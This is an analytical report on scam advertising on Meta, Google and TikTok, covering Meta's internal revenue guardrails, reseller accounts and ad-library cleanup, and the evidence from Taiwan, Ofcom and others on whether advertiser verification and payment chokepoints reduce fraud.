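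The limit on lost revenue made it harder to use a lower threshold. Meta's staff estimated that the scam ads with the highest legal risk, including those that impersonated brands or public figures, earned $3.5 billion every six months. The $135 million limit was about 4 per cent of that. The team could have removed somewhat more than 4 per cent of these ads within the limit, because another advertiser usually buys the slot when Meta blocks an ad. But revenue lost by mistakenly blocking honest ads also counted towards the limit. Stone says the limit wasn't a hard one, but the manager in charge told staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

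Staff also compared the $3.5 billion in revenue with the likely penalties. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, and according to one document, the revenue would almost certainly exceed the cost of any settlement. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* takes this to mean that Meta was preparing to pay a small fine and avoid any dramatic loss of revenue. Meta moved faster in Taiwan, where staff calculated that fines for unverified scam ads would exceed its entire profit there.

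### Charging suspects more

Meta called its higher prices for suspected fraudsters "penalty bids". Before each auction, its systems estimate the chance that an advertiser is a fraudster. Advertisers who are likely scammers but fall below the threshold for a ban have to pay more to win.

Reuters doesn't give the formula, but a made-up auction shows how such a penalty could work. Suppose the winner pays just enough to beat the next bid, and a suspect must beat every other bid by 50 per cent. An honest shop bids $10 for a thousand views. A suspect that bids $14 would normally win and pay $10. With the penalty, it would need to bid $15, so the shop wins and pays about $9.33, which is the suspect's bid divided by 1.5. A suspect that bids $20 still wins, but pays $15 instead of $10.

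In this example, Meta loses 67 cents when the penalty works and gains $5 when it doesn't. Real auctions could produce a different balance, and Stone said Meta's overall ad revenue fell slightly in tests. That counts against the suspicion that Meta designed the penalty to make money. Meta hasn't said how much scam reports fell.

The penalty is most likely to deter scammers who earn little from each ad. A fake shoe shop might give up, while someone who uses a deepfake to sell a worthless investment can probably afford the higher price. Honest businesses that Meta's systems wrongly suspect may also have to stop advertising, because many have thin profit margins. The penalty works like a tax on suspected fraud, but Meta keeps the money and the victims get none of it.

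Charging advertisers more because they are suspected of fraud also weakens any claim that Meta didn't know. A platform that does this can say it wasn't sure, but its suspicion gave it a reason to look more closely.

In 2024 Meta found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke Meta's rules against deceptive practices. Meta responded by charging the company more. Reporters who tried to visit the company's listed headquarters found a residential street in a mountain town nearly two hours from Beijing, where the listed address did not exist. Meta says it later cut ties with the company.

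### How Meta sells ads through resellers

China's government blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. These companies spent $18.4 billion with Meta in 2024, about 11 per cent of its revenue. Meta calculated that about 19 per cent of that money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

Businesses in China can't easily use Meta's platforms themselves, so Meta sells most of its ads there through 11 large agencies, known as top-tier resellers. It pays them a commission of roughly 10 per cent to find advertisers and run their ads from "agency accounts". The top agencies share these accounts with smaller, second-tier agencies, which rent them to advertisers. An advertiser who rents an account this way may never deal with Meta or the top agency.

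Reselling takes away much of a platform's usual advantage in knowing its advertisers, because the account belongs to an agency rather than to the advertiser. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study the problem, found that buying access to an account was "trivially easy". It also reported that advertisers used AI to make fake documents in case Meta asked who they were.

Agency accounts came with extra protection. When Meta's systems flagged an ordinary advertiser's ad, they often took it down immediately. An ad from a top agency's account stayed up until a person had reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. The review was meant to prevent mistakes, and it does protect honest exporters from faulty software. But the ad kept running in the meantime, and Meta's own staff wrote that the delay was long enough for scammers to reach huge numbers of people. One official partner,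 Yinolink, promised clients an "80% lower chance of suspension".

In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta cut the share of the company's Chinese revenue that came from banned ads from 19 to 9 per cent. Meta then paused the team's work, which one document attributed to an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", referring to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. Meta later disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to 16 per cent. There was no comparison group, but enforcement was probably the cause, since the share fell during the crackdown and rose afterwards.

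Stone said the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg did not order it disbanded and had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Meta also said it had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners in 18 months, usually before anyone saw them.

Meta stopped approving new second-tier agencies in 2023 because of the harm they caused, but it lifted the freeze after the pivot. Lazarus (2025) reports in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* that Meta let 4,000 agencies back in. Their ads were worth $240 million a year, half of it from ads that broke Meta's rules. Meta restored the freeze in late 2024.

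In May 2025, staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million worth of banned ads in a month. More than three-quarters of the spending came from protected accounts. When someone asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, a colleague replied that "the revenue impact is too high." Staff proposed closing accounts that had spent only $2.8 million of the total. Stone said the figures weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

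Rob Leathern, a former Meta executive, told Lazarus that platforms should measure how often each agency's advertisers break the rules and drop the worst agencies. That would give agencies a reason to check their clients, and Meta already has the data. In early 2025 Meta began paying lower commissions to agencies that brought in too many bad ads, but Reuters found little sign that many had changed their behaviour.

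### An undercover purchase

In November 2025 Horwitz tested the reseller system by trying to buy scam-like ads. He set up a flimsy website and Facebook pages for a business called "Jeff Horwitz Research". In his ads, he showed cash and cryptocurrency raining down on a man at a computer and asked viewers whether they wanted to earn 10 per cent a week, which compounds to more than 14,000 per cent a year.

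He contacted three agencies:

| Agency | Based in | In Meta's partner directory? | Source shown on the rented account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluefocus | Vietnam | Yes | GatherOne, one of Meta's top Chinese partners |
| Green Orange | Hong Kong | Yes | Coty Tuqa, which Meta says is not an official partner |
| Uproas | Estonia | No | A unit of Cheetah Mobile, another leading Chinese partner |

Horwitz gave his real name. Each agency asked whether he intended to follow Meta's rules. He said he didn't and showed them the ads. All three accepted him for a slightly higher commission, and within hours he had an account from each. The agencies charged a signup fee of $30 or less, plus a share of his spending, payable in advance in cryptocurrency.

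Horwitz planned to spend about $300 and chose to advertise in the United States, Britain, the European Union, India and Brazil. Meta's system did not let him choose Taiwan or Singapore, which require advertiser verification. The ads began to go live within 20 minutes, ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 people. After four days they had received well over 100 clicks and inquiries from more than three dozen people. One was a man in North Carolina who had been "up all night looking for work". Horwitz told everyone who inquired that he was a reporter and that the returns were too good to be true.

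If he spent the full $300, each inquiry cost him about $8 at most. At that rate, a scammer who persuaded one in 30 people who inquired to invest $250, the amount Balaram first put into Quantum AI, would roughly break even on the ads, and anything deposited beyond that would be profit.

Meta's Advantage+ feature also offered to make the ads more persuasive and generated ten variants, some with AI-generated people of different ethnicities. One read, "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and advertised a steady weekly income from a "proven system". Meta suggested that Horwitz approve all ten so it could test them and spend his money on whichever worked best. He declined, partly because some of the new claims were false.

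Advertisers normally supply the content of their ads, but here the platform proposed claims that its customer hadn't made. Meta would have a harder time blaming the advertiser alone for such an ad. Rhode Island has since alleged in a lawsuit that Meta's AI tools sometimes helped scammers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*).

Bluefocus told Reuters that it doesn't run banned ads, and a day later someone using the agency's official WhatsApp account offered Horwitz $500 to help create fake American accounts. Green Orange, Uproas, GatherOne and Cheetah Mobile did not reply to Reuters. Stone said that Meta forbids its Chinese partners to work with foreign resellers. Meta deleted its partner directory and began reviewing the program and some of the partners.

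One reporter's small test can't show how often such ads get through. Horwitz doesn't report that Meta ever flagged the ads he ran through the agencies, so the extra human review may have made no difference. He also didn't impersonate anyone, so he didn't test whether Meta's face matching would have caught a deepfake. The test does show that an advertiser could openly say he planned to break the rules and still get an account through agencies that Meta had described as "trusted experts".

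### Why ad libraries can mislead

Regulators in Japan used Meta's ad library to judge how well the company dealt with scams, including fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. In 2024 Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify all its advertisers. Its staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scam ads, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. According to Reuters, they wanted such ads to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

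After a few months, the staff found fewer than 100 scam ads in a week, and none in the last four days. A Japanese legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the rules that Meta feared. Meta then added the method to a "general global playbook" for other markets, including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. It also changed the library to show only active ads by default, which hid the ones it had already blocked.

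Stone said this is not misleading, because Meta removes the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. Each deletion does protect people, but regulators were treating their searches as a sample of all the ads. If a country has 10,000 scam ads and Meta deletes the 500 that the usual searches find, those searches will then return nothing, although 95 per cent of the scam ads are still running.

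If outsiders find fewer scam ads in the library, that is therefore only weak evidence that there are fewer scams. The evidence is especially weak when a study starts from a famous name, as Fenimore Harper's did with Keir Starmer, because Meta can predict the search. A high count is still informative, since researchers can't find ads that never ran. Regulators could get a better estimate by asking Meta for a random sample of all the ads it has shown, including those it later removed.

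Meta's library also left out what advertisers had spent on non-political ads, which it dropped once they stopped running, as *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) explains. The EU's Digital Services Act makes large platforms keep ads in their libraries for a year, but if they remove an ad because its content is illegal or breaks their rules, the library must give the reason and leave out the ad's content and the names of the advertiser and payer. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) points out that this stops illegal content from spreading further but makes moderation less transparent. Outsiders can count the removed ads, but they can't check whether the ads used deepfakes or came from the same advertiser.

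### Evidence on other companies

No comparable set of internal documents from Google or TikTok seems to have become public, so Meta may look worse partly because outsiders know more about it. But in April 2025, Meta's own staff reviewed online forums where fraudsters discuss their work and concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta than on Google. Propellerfish likewise found that TikTok was stricter with Chinese advertisers and that Google required thorough identity checks. This evidence is indirect, but Meta had no obvious reason to overstate in private how strict its rivals were.

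The consumer organisation BEUC tested how the companies respond to complaints. Between December 2025 and March 2026, it and 13 consumer groups reported 893 ads that they considered fraudulent. BEUC's *Sponsored by Scammers* (2026) gives the results:

| Platform | Ads reported | Removed after the report | Report rejected | Report ignored | Gone before review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 503 | 146 (29%) | 216 (43%) | 90 (18%) | 51 (10%) |
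| TikTok | 360 | 79 (22%) | 74 (21%) | 73 (20%) | 134 (37%) |
| Google | 30 | 18 (60%) | 7 (23%) | 5 (17%) | 0 |

Google removed the largest share of the ads reported to it, but 30 ads are too few for a reliable comparison. TikTok's result depends on why so many ads had disappeared before it reviewed them. If TikTok had already caught them, it dealt with 59 per cent of the ads, about the same as Google. If the scammers had ended their campaigns, it dealt with only 22 per cent. The consumer groups also decided for themselves which ads were fraudulent, so the platforms may have been right to reject some of the reports.

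Google and Meta rejected the complaints, according to Dawn's *Google, Meta, TikTok hit by EU consumer complaints*, and TikTok said that it acts against violations and that scams affect the whole industry. Google said in its defence that it blocks over 99 per cent of violating ads before they run. That percentage covers only the ads Google caught, and nobody outside Google knows how many it missed. Search Engine Land's *Gemini helped Google block more than 99% of bad ads* reports that Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads in 2025, so up to 83 million of these could have run before Google stopped them.

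Help Net Security's *Scareware ads keep running on Google's transparency tool, even after they're reported* describes a study by researchers at New York University and Radboud University, who used AI models to look for deceptive ads among 188,000 software ads from Google's ad library. The models identified 238 ads with fake virus warnings or similar scares, 3,346 with false claims, and 258 that hid who was behind them. The researchers reported a sample to Google, which removed some but left others up even after agreeing that they broke its rules. In one case, Google took down an ad that led to a malicious domain while 41 other ads for the same domain kept running.

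The AI models took less than 12 hours to classify the ads, on a processor that cost $1.57 an hour. A regulator could afford to check a large part of a library this way instead of searching for a few celebrity names, which would make it much harder for a platform to clean up the results in advance.

Most evidence on the open-display chain comes from published ads. ProPublica found that an ad network called AdStyle had placed fake endorsements by Oprah Winfrey, Elon Musk and other celebrities on right-wing websites around the world, and that the publishers earned money from each click. Which? traced similar ads to Taboola. Neither investigation could show how certain an ad network must be before it bans an advertiser, or whether it limits how much revenue it will give up to enforce its rules.

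### What Meta changed in 2026

Meta has begun to publish figures on scams in its regular reports on harmful content. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) estimates how prevalent violent content is on Facebook, but for scam ads it gives the number removed. That number could rise because Meta got better at catching scams or because scammers placed more ads. An estimate of how often people see scam ads would be more useful, and the 15 billion figure shows that Meta has been able to make one.

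Meta (2026) also announced that verified advertisers would bring in 90 per cent of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70 per cent, and that the rest would come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. Meta had projected that scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. The plan therefore depends on how well Meta can tell which advertisers are low-risk, and on whom it verifies. Two of the accounts that Horwitz rented came from established Chinese agencies, and a check on either agency would not have identified him.

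## Before-and-after evidence on advertiser verification

Advertiser verification means checking who an advertiser is before its ads run. Meta has promised to earn 90 per cent of its ad revenue from verified advertisers. But "verified" can refer to at least four checks, and a scammer who fails one may pass another.

### Four checks and the scams they stop

| Check | What it establishes | What it can stop | What can still get through |
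|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | The advertiser controls a working email address or phone number | Bots that sign up with invented details; banned advertisers who reuse their old details | Anyone with a new phone number |
| Legal identity | The advertiser is a real person or a registered company | Scammers who can't risk giving a name; banned advertisers who return under the same name | Shell companies, paid frontmen, stolen accounts |
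| Licence | The advertiser may legally sell the product | Unlicensed investment platforms, whoever owns them | Scams involving products that need no licence, such as shoes |
| Authority | The advertiser acts for the person or organisation shown | Fake bank ads, fake celebrity endorsements | Scams that use invented people or brands |

Suppose scammers want to promote a crypto platform with the David Attenborough deepfake. A contact check would hardly slow them down. An identity check might deter them, or they might get around it by paying somebody else to show a passport. A licence check would stop them in Britain, provided the platform recognised that the ad was selling an investment. An authority check would stop them if the platform asked whether Attenborough had agreed to appear.

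The draft rules in Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Volume 3* (2026) would require large services to check every new advertising account before British users can see its ads. They would have to confirm that the account holder works for, or on behalf of, whoever the ads promote. Ofcom suggests several ways to do this.

An advertiser could prove that it controls an email address at the organisation's domain by entering a code sent there. It could also pay with a company card, which the platform can identify from the card's first digits. The platform can then check the billing address and charge a token amount to confirm that the card works. Or the advertiser could add a code from the platform to the organisation's domain record, the settings that direct traffic to its website. As with ads.txt, only someone who controls the domain can make this change. A sole trader with none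 of these could prove their legal name instead.

Agencies are harder to check because they advertise for many clients. Ofcom proposes vouching, in which the platform asks at least one client whether the agency represents it. Ofcom reasons that an agency with one genuine client probably has others. But an agency could have one honest client and ten fraudulent ones, and the agencies that rented accounts to Jeff Horwitz may well have had honest clients too. Ofcom would partly address this risk by expecting platforms to check again in certain circumstances, such as when an agency starts advertising a much better-known brand.

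Ofcom's check also leaves a gap for deepfakes. It verifies that the account holder represents the advertised business, but the person in the video may have no connection to that business. Scammers who call their own business GreenTrade can truthfully say they represent it. Ofcom expects the check to work best against accounts that pretend to be someone else, and to prevent only some of the impersonation within ads. To stop the GreenTrade ad, a platform would also have to recognise Attenborough's face and ask for his permission.

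### Taiwan's law and its fines

Taiwan offers the most detailed evidence on verification because both its government and Meta measured the results. Before the rules changed, Taiwanese people were losing NT$400 million (about $13 million) a day to scams, and 70 per cent of the losses were tied to Facebook, according to a magazine investigation described in Digital Watch's *Taiwan targets Facebook scam ads with new penalties*.

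In 2023 Taiwan passed a law requiring social media platforms to verify anyone who advertised financial products. Meta asked for more time and got it. Over the following months it failed to satisfy the regulators, according to a Reuters investigation of Meta's internal documents that Carrier Management reprinted. In 2024 the regulators extended the verification requirement to all advertisers.

The new rules are part of the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which Taiwan enacted in July 2024. Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* explains that since 1 January 2025, four companies (Google, Meta, TikTok and the messaging service LINE) have had to verify who places each ad and who pays for it. They must normally display both names. They must also label AI-generated likenesses of people and remove suspected scams within 24 hours of an official notice.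 The disclosure duty also covers ads that arrive through outside ad networks, so a platform can't blame those networks for a missing name.

The law lets platforms vary how they verify advertisers according to the risk each one poses. Acceptable methods include digital signatures, one-time codes and comparing bank account details, so a low-risk advertiser may have to do little more than type in a code.

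Regulators told Meta it would be fined $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff concluded that leaving Taiwan would be cheaper than disobeying, and the company hurried to comply. Its actual fines have been much smaller.

In May 2025 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs fined Meta NT$1 million (about $33,000) for two ads that didn't disclose who was behind them, the first penalty of its kind, according to the Taipei Times (2025). A separate fine of NT$15 million covered 23 cases (TRT World, *Taiwan fines Meta with over $512,000 for lacking advertiser transparency*, 2025). Together, the two fines averaged about $22,000 per case.

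In August the ministry fined Meta another NT$2.5 million for failing to remove false ads within 24 hours. The city of Taipei had reported 1,763 violations in less than a month. TVBS News reports that Meta removed 77 of the ads late and that the other 1,686 lacked proper information about the advertiser. Even if the whole fine was for the 77 late removals, it was only about US$1,060 per ad. The 1,686 ads also show that Meta was still far from fully complying six months after the duty took effect.

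### Why 96 per cent and 29 per cent could both be right

The ministry told Reuters that stricter regulation had reduced the rate of investment scam ads by 96 per cent over the past year, and of impersonation scam ads by 94 per cent. Meta found a much smaller effect in its own tests, where scam ads immediately fell by up to 29 per cent in markets that required verification, including Taiwan and Singapore.

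The two sets of figures may describe different ads. The ministry gave separate results for investment scams and impersonation, while Meta's estimate seems to cover all scam ads, including those for fake shops. If investment scams made up 30 per cent of all scam ads, a 96 per cent fall in them would reduce the total by 29 per cent even if the number of other scam ads stayed the same. Neither the ministry nor Meta has published what share of scam ads were investment scams.

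The two figures may also reflect different measures. Meta was testing verification, but the ministry was crediting a whole year of stricter regulation. During that year Taiwan also built an AI system to scan ads on Meta's platforms and opened a portal where the public could report scams. From May 2025 Taipei sent Meta a removal notice every day or two, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *MODA Accelerates Takedown of Fraudulent Content by Digitizing Workflows*. If verification prevented 29 out of 100 scam ads, the other measures would have had to stop 67 of the remaining 71 to produce a 96 per cent fall. That is a large share, but it could be possible when police, city officials and software are all looking for the same kind of ad.

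The ministry's figures could also be too high. Ofcom points out that the 96 per cent figure came without definitions or a baseline, so it may partly reflect changes in how people detected or reported the ads. For example, a scanner trained on last year's investment scam ads will count fewer of them if scammers change their wording, even if the number of scams has not fallen.

Meta's removals show that scammers were still submitting ads in Taiwan in large numbers a year and a half after verification became compulsory. The Ministry of Digital Affairs reported in September 2026 that Meta had removed 10.9 million scam ads there between March 2024 and mid-July 2026. The website KOCPC reports that Meta removed more than 3.1 million of those in 2026. Removals therefore averaged about 355,000 a month before 2026 and 475,000 a month since, though the increase may be because Meta became better at catching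 the ads.

Police figures are more encouraging. KOCPC reports that 43 per cent fewer people reported telephone and online fraud in July 2026 than in August 2024, and that losses fell by 71 per cent. These figures measure harm to victims, which matters more than the number of ads. But they compare only two months and include frauds unrelated to advertising.

Taiwan's measures together have probably reduced investment scams substantially. The evidence for verification on its own is weaker. Meta's figure of 29 per cent is the best estimate available, but it is the highest result from the company's tests, it measures the immediate effect, and Meta hasn't published its method.

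### Where the blocked ads went

Advertisers on Meta's platforms can choose several countries for one campaign, and Meta's software divides the budget among them. When Taiwan's rules prevented an unverified advertiser from showing ads there, the software spent the money in the other countries. One internal document from March 2025 stated that "revenue was redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and added, "This would go for harm as well."

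This movement of scams from one place to another is called displacement. Horwitz couldn't advertise in Taiwan or Singapore, so he ran his ads elsewhere. A scammer who selects many countries at once wouldn't need to plan the move.

The net effect of a national verification rule on the number of scam ads people see worldwide is:

net reduction = A × (1 − d × v)

A is the number of scam ad views the rule prevents in the country that adopts it, and d is the share of the advertising money behind those views that moves to other countries. Because ad prices differ between countries, the formula also includes v, the number of views elsewhere that cost as much as one view at home.

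Suppose people in a country see a million scam ads a month, and verification prevents 29 per cent of those views, so A is 290,000. If scammers move 60 per cent of the money they would have spent on the prevented views to countries where ads cost the same, d is 0.6 and v is 1. They buy 174,000 extra views abroad, so the net reduction is 116,000. The country's regulator would report a 29 per cent fall, but the worldwide reduction would be less than 12 per cent of the country's original total.

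If ads were much cheaper abroad, the rule could even increase the number of scam ads people see worldwide. In this example, that would happen if the price of one view at home bought more than about 1.7 views elsewhere. More views might not mean more harm, though, since victims in poorer countries may have less money to lose.

Meta's documents, as Reuters describes them, contain no figure for d. Reuters reports that Meta recouped much of the revenue it lost, so the share was probably large. A government still has good reason to require verification, because its own citizens benefit in full. But other countries may then receive more scams, and a briefing prepared for Mark Zuckerberg warned that their regulators were likely to crack down in turn.

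Staff concluded that unless Meta enforced verification globally, it would only move scams from one country to another. Under a worldwide rule, scammers could not avoid verification by switching countries on Meta's platforms, but they could still move to other companies' platforms or use accounts that had already passed the check.

### Singapore, Britain and two earlier attempts

Singapore adds little to the evidence from Taiwan, because Reuters doesn't report a separate result for it. In February 2024, police there said more than 90 per cent of victims of social media fraud had encountered the scam on Facebook or Instagram. After Reuters asked about Meta's documents, Singapore said it would broaden its verification rules, including some that require facial recognition to protect public figures. The authorities evidently didn't think the existing checks were enough to stop impersonation.

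The largest reported fall in scam ads followed a licence check. In 2021 Google began to accept financial ads in Britain only if a firm authorised by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had placed or approved them. According to the FCA, which Ofcom quotes, financial scam ads on Google initially fell by nearly 100 per cent. There is no later figure to show whether the improvement lasted, and some scammers probably moved to other platforms. Still, for this kind of scam a licence check has a clear advantage over an identity check, because a fake investment platform can easily find somebody with a passport but would struggle to get FCA authorisation.

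Scammers often quote a genuine firm's reference number and link to a copy of its website, so the platform has to do more than look up a name. Ofcom therefore proposes that platforms find the firm on the FCA's register, then send a code to an email address at the domain listed there. Platforms would also check the FCA's list of about 18,000 firms it suspects of operating without permission.

This would affect very few honest businesses. Ofcom estimates that a large service takes on about 400,000 new advertising accounts a year, of which only about 1,000 belong to financial advertisers. Financial ads are hard to find among all the others, because a scammer won't say that an ad is for an investment.

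Reuters tested Facebook's checks with an invented ad for a high-return investment, which it deliberately didn't declare as financial. Meta let the ad run in Britain, where checks on financial advertisers are voluntary. In Australia, where platforms must verify that financial advertisers have a licence, Meta stopped the same ad and asked for proof of authorisation. One ad can't establish how reliable either system is, but it shows that Meta had software that could recognise an undeclared financial ad and wasn't using it to the same effect in Britain. Ofcom plans to propose that platforms scan all ads to identify undeclared financial ones.

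Google began phasing in identity checks for all its advertisers in 2020, and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90 per cent of them. It doesn't appear to have published a before-and-after comparison, although the gradual introduction was a good opportunity to make one. Meta's staff thought Google was the harder place to advertise scams, which is consistent with verification having some effect. But the fake support ads that Dekker found appeared several years after the checks began.

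Meta's experience with political ads is less encouraging. Russian advertisers posed as Americans during the 2016 election, and some paid in roubles. In 2018, Meta began requiring anyone placing political ads in the United States to provide an identity document and a confirmed American address. Rob Leathern, who oversaw the work, expected Meta to extend the checks to other advertisers.

Yet the scammers that the Tech Transparency Project later found, including the one with the Donald Trump deepfake, were all political advertisers. Unless they evaded the check, they had shown Meta an identity document before running the scams. Verification may have made them easier to trace, but it didn't stop them from advertising. Meta's requirements also did not include asking Trump whether he had agreed to appear.

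### What verification costs

In 2024 Meta asked a company that verifies advertisers for Google what it would charge. The company quoted at least $20 per advertiser, which one document described as too expensive. Stone said Meta turned the company down because its process took too long, not because of the cost.

Meta estimated that verifying all its advertisers would cost about $2 billion, or 1.2 per cent of its 2024 revenue. At $20 each, that would pay for 100 million checks, so the estimate either covers a very large number of accounts or includes other costs. Meta's staff also thought the company could lose up to 4.8 per cent of its revenue, or about $7.9 billion at 2024 levels, by blocking advertisers that remained unverified.

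Only part of that lost revenue would be a loss to society. Some would come from honest businesses that couldn't or wouldn't complete the check, but much of it would be money that scammers now pay Meta. In 2022 Meta found that 70 per cent of its newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illegal goods or "low quality" products. Stone said Meta routinely disables such accounts, some on the day they are created.

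The cost also helps explain why Meta could tolerate verification rules in Taiwan but resisted them elsewhere. When one country requires verification, Meta can recover much of the lost revenue by showing the blocked ads in other countries. A worldwide rule would prevent this, so it would be more effective and cost Meta more.

Ofcom's estimates are far lower because they cover simpler checks. Ofcom assumes that a supplier would charge about £0.04 to verify an email address and £0.05 to verify a phone number, so checking 400,000 new accounts would cost a service £16,000 to £20,000 a year. At $20 each, 400,000 identity checks would cost $8 million. Ofcom estimates that all its proposed account checks would cost £48,000 to £108,000 a year, plus up to £313,000 to set up. It admits these figures are probably too low because they leave out the extra checks on risky accounts.

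Even $20 is small compared with what victims lose. Balaram's first payment to Quantum AI was $250, so checks would pay for themselves if they prevented one such loss for every 12 advertisers checked. However, the savings would go to victims rather than to the platforms that pay for the checks.

### How far Meta had got by December 2026

Meta considered promising to verify all its advertisers in 2025, partly so that it could "set our own definitions of verification", but it postponed and then cancelled the announcement. Its staff had also written a plan for delaying compulsory rules. Meta would first offer a voluntary scheme, then after six months make verification mandatory for "new and risky" advertisers. If a government still insisted on verifying every advertiser, Meta would ask for an extension.

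The policy Meta announced for Thailand resembles the middle stage of that plan. In October 2025, Meta began requiring verification from advertisers who reach people in Thailand and meet its risk criteria, according to *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand* (Hyde-Carter, 2025) on Meta's website. Checking the riskiest advertisers first is sensible, and Ofcom suggests that services do the same with existing accounts. It becomes a delaying tactic only if the other advertisers never have to be verified.

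According to a Meta executive quoted by The Media Leader, verified advertisers provided 55 per cent of Meta's ad revenue in 2024, before the share rose to 70 per cent and Meta set its target of 90 per cent by the end of 2026. As late as 19 November 2026, Meta's policy director for Türkiye and Azerbaijan said that 50 per cent of "our advertisers" were verified, according to Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026). It isn't clear whether she meant advertisers in Türkiye or worldwide.

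Her figure is a share of advertisers, while Meta's target is a share of revenue, so Meta isn't necessarily behind schedule. If large advertisers verify first, Meta could reach 90 per cent of revenue with half its advertisers still unverified. Revenue is a poor measure of safety because a scammer with a budget as small as Horwitz's hardly affects the percentage but can still reach thousands of people.

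Meta has said little about the results of verification. In describing its progress in 2025, it wrote that there were signs verification was working but, as PPC Land noted, gave no figures. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission criticised Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) for failing to detect fake accounts that posted large numbers of scam ads, often automatically. It listed advertiser verification among the possible remedies.

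### How scammers get round the checks

Verification gives scammers more reason to steal or rent accounts that have already passed it. Ofcom acknowledges this risk and proposes stronger account security and repeat checks when an account changes its name, becomes active after a long silence, or starts to advertise something different. These checks could catch a stolen page like the weather forecaster's. They would work less well on a rented account that has always carried ads for many clients, so a platform also needs to know which client is behind each ad.

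Shell companies are a particular problem for identity checks because a scammer can register one in a country with lax registration rules, and the platform will then find a genuine entry in an official register. But registering a company doesn't give the scammer a financial licence or control of a bank's website. If the platform also records the payment card and phone number behind each account, it can recognise a banned scammer who returns with a new company but the same card.

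AI makes forged documents easier to produce, and some advertisers have already used it to deceive Meta. A photo of a passport or business certificate is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be. A company email address or domain record is harder to fake because the advertiser has to control the email account or domain. Scammers could still register a domain that looks like a bank's and prove that they control it, so the platform has to get the correct address from a reliable source, such as the FCA's register, rather than from the advertiser.

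None of these defences is complete, but some hinder scammers more than others. A scammer who has to replace a company, a card and a phone number after every ban can run fewer campaigns than one who needs only a new email address.

### What the checks cost honest advertisers

A gardener who advertises on Facebook may have no company email address, corporate card or entry in a company register. Ofcom accepts that some small businesses will fail its checks for such reasons, and expects appeals to help them. Meta exempts low-risk businesses such as "mom and pops" from verification, according to EMARKETER's *Meta expands advertiser verification amid scam concerns*. This saves honest shops some trouble but gives scammers a reason to pose as small local businesses.

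A better compromise would be to let unverified advertisers start under tight limits. Ofcom suggests that platforms restrict risky accounts by capping their spending or audience, refusing their video ads, or reviewing each ad before it runs. The gardener could still reach a few hundred people nearby, and the video restriction would block a deepfake video. The spending cap would need to be well below what Horwitz spent.

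Privacy is a more serious concern, because identity checks could require platforms to collect millions of passports. A leak could expose advertisers to fraud, and publishing the names of people who pay for ads could endanger someone who advertises a support group or a controversial cause. But a platform can verify a name without publishing it, and it could delete the copy of the passport after the check, though it would still have to keep enough information to recognise people it has banned. Taiwan also requires names to be disclosed, but lets platforms show only one if both the advertiser and the payer are verified and low-risk.

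Stone told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other tools that have more impact. The presence of scammers among Meta's political advertisers supports his view, as does the number of scam ads that Meta still removes in Taiwan. However, Meta's own analysis in Taiwan found that unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as those that had submitted their details. Honest businesses may be more willing to verify, so the comparison doesn't prove that verification improved anyone's behavior. But it does suggest that willingness to verify is useful for deciding which advertisers need closer checks.

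Meta's documents indicate that it could introduce universal checks in any country within six weeks, so it could test how much verification adds. It could extend the checks to a few randomly chosen groups of countries at a time and publish how often people saw scam ads, both there and in the countries still waiting. This would measure both the local effect and any displacement of scam ads to other countries. Neither the ministry's 96 per cent figure nor Meta's 29 per cent figure measures both.

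## Studies of chokepoints in payments, accounts and web infrastructure

Advertiser verification targets the advertising account, but the people behind the David Attenborough deepfake also need a domain for their website, a way to talk to victims, and somewhere to receive the money. Any of these is a chokepoint if many scams depend on it, few firms control it, and scammers can't easily replace it. Pressure on those few firms could stop many scams at once. The best evidence on how well this works comes from older research on spam emails that advertised pills, fake watches and pirated software.

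### Which companies spammers depended on

By 2011 a large industry filtered spam, but little was known about which of the spammers' suppliers would be hardest to replace. To find out, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (*Click Trajectories*, 2011) collected almost a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010. Their crawlers opened pages on the domains that accounted for 98 per cent of those addresses, and software grouped the pages that looked alike. The researchers traced 69,002 domains to 45 sales programs, which typically supplied the websites, took the payments and paid spammers a commission on each sale.

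The researchers then attempted 120 purchases across all the major programs, using a new prepaid Visa card each time. For the 76 orders that went through, the card issuer told them which bank had requested the money. One email advertised a shop called Pharmacy Express. A Russian company had registered the shop's domain, a machine in China directed browsers to the website, and a machine in Brazil hosted it. The payment page was in Turkey and the shop's bank was in Azerbaijan. The pills arrived from India ten days after the order.

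Finally, the researchers counted how many firms controlled each stage and estimated how hard each would be to replace.

| Stage | Share handled by the largest firm | What a replacement took |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registrar | Almost 40% | Under $1 for a domain bought in bulk |
| Web host | Just over 10% | As little as $30 a month |
| Shop's bank | Over 60% | Setup fees and days or weeks of checks |

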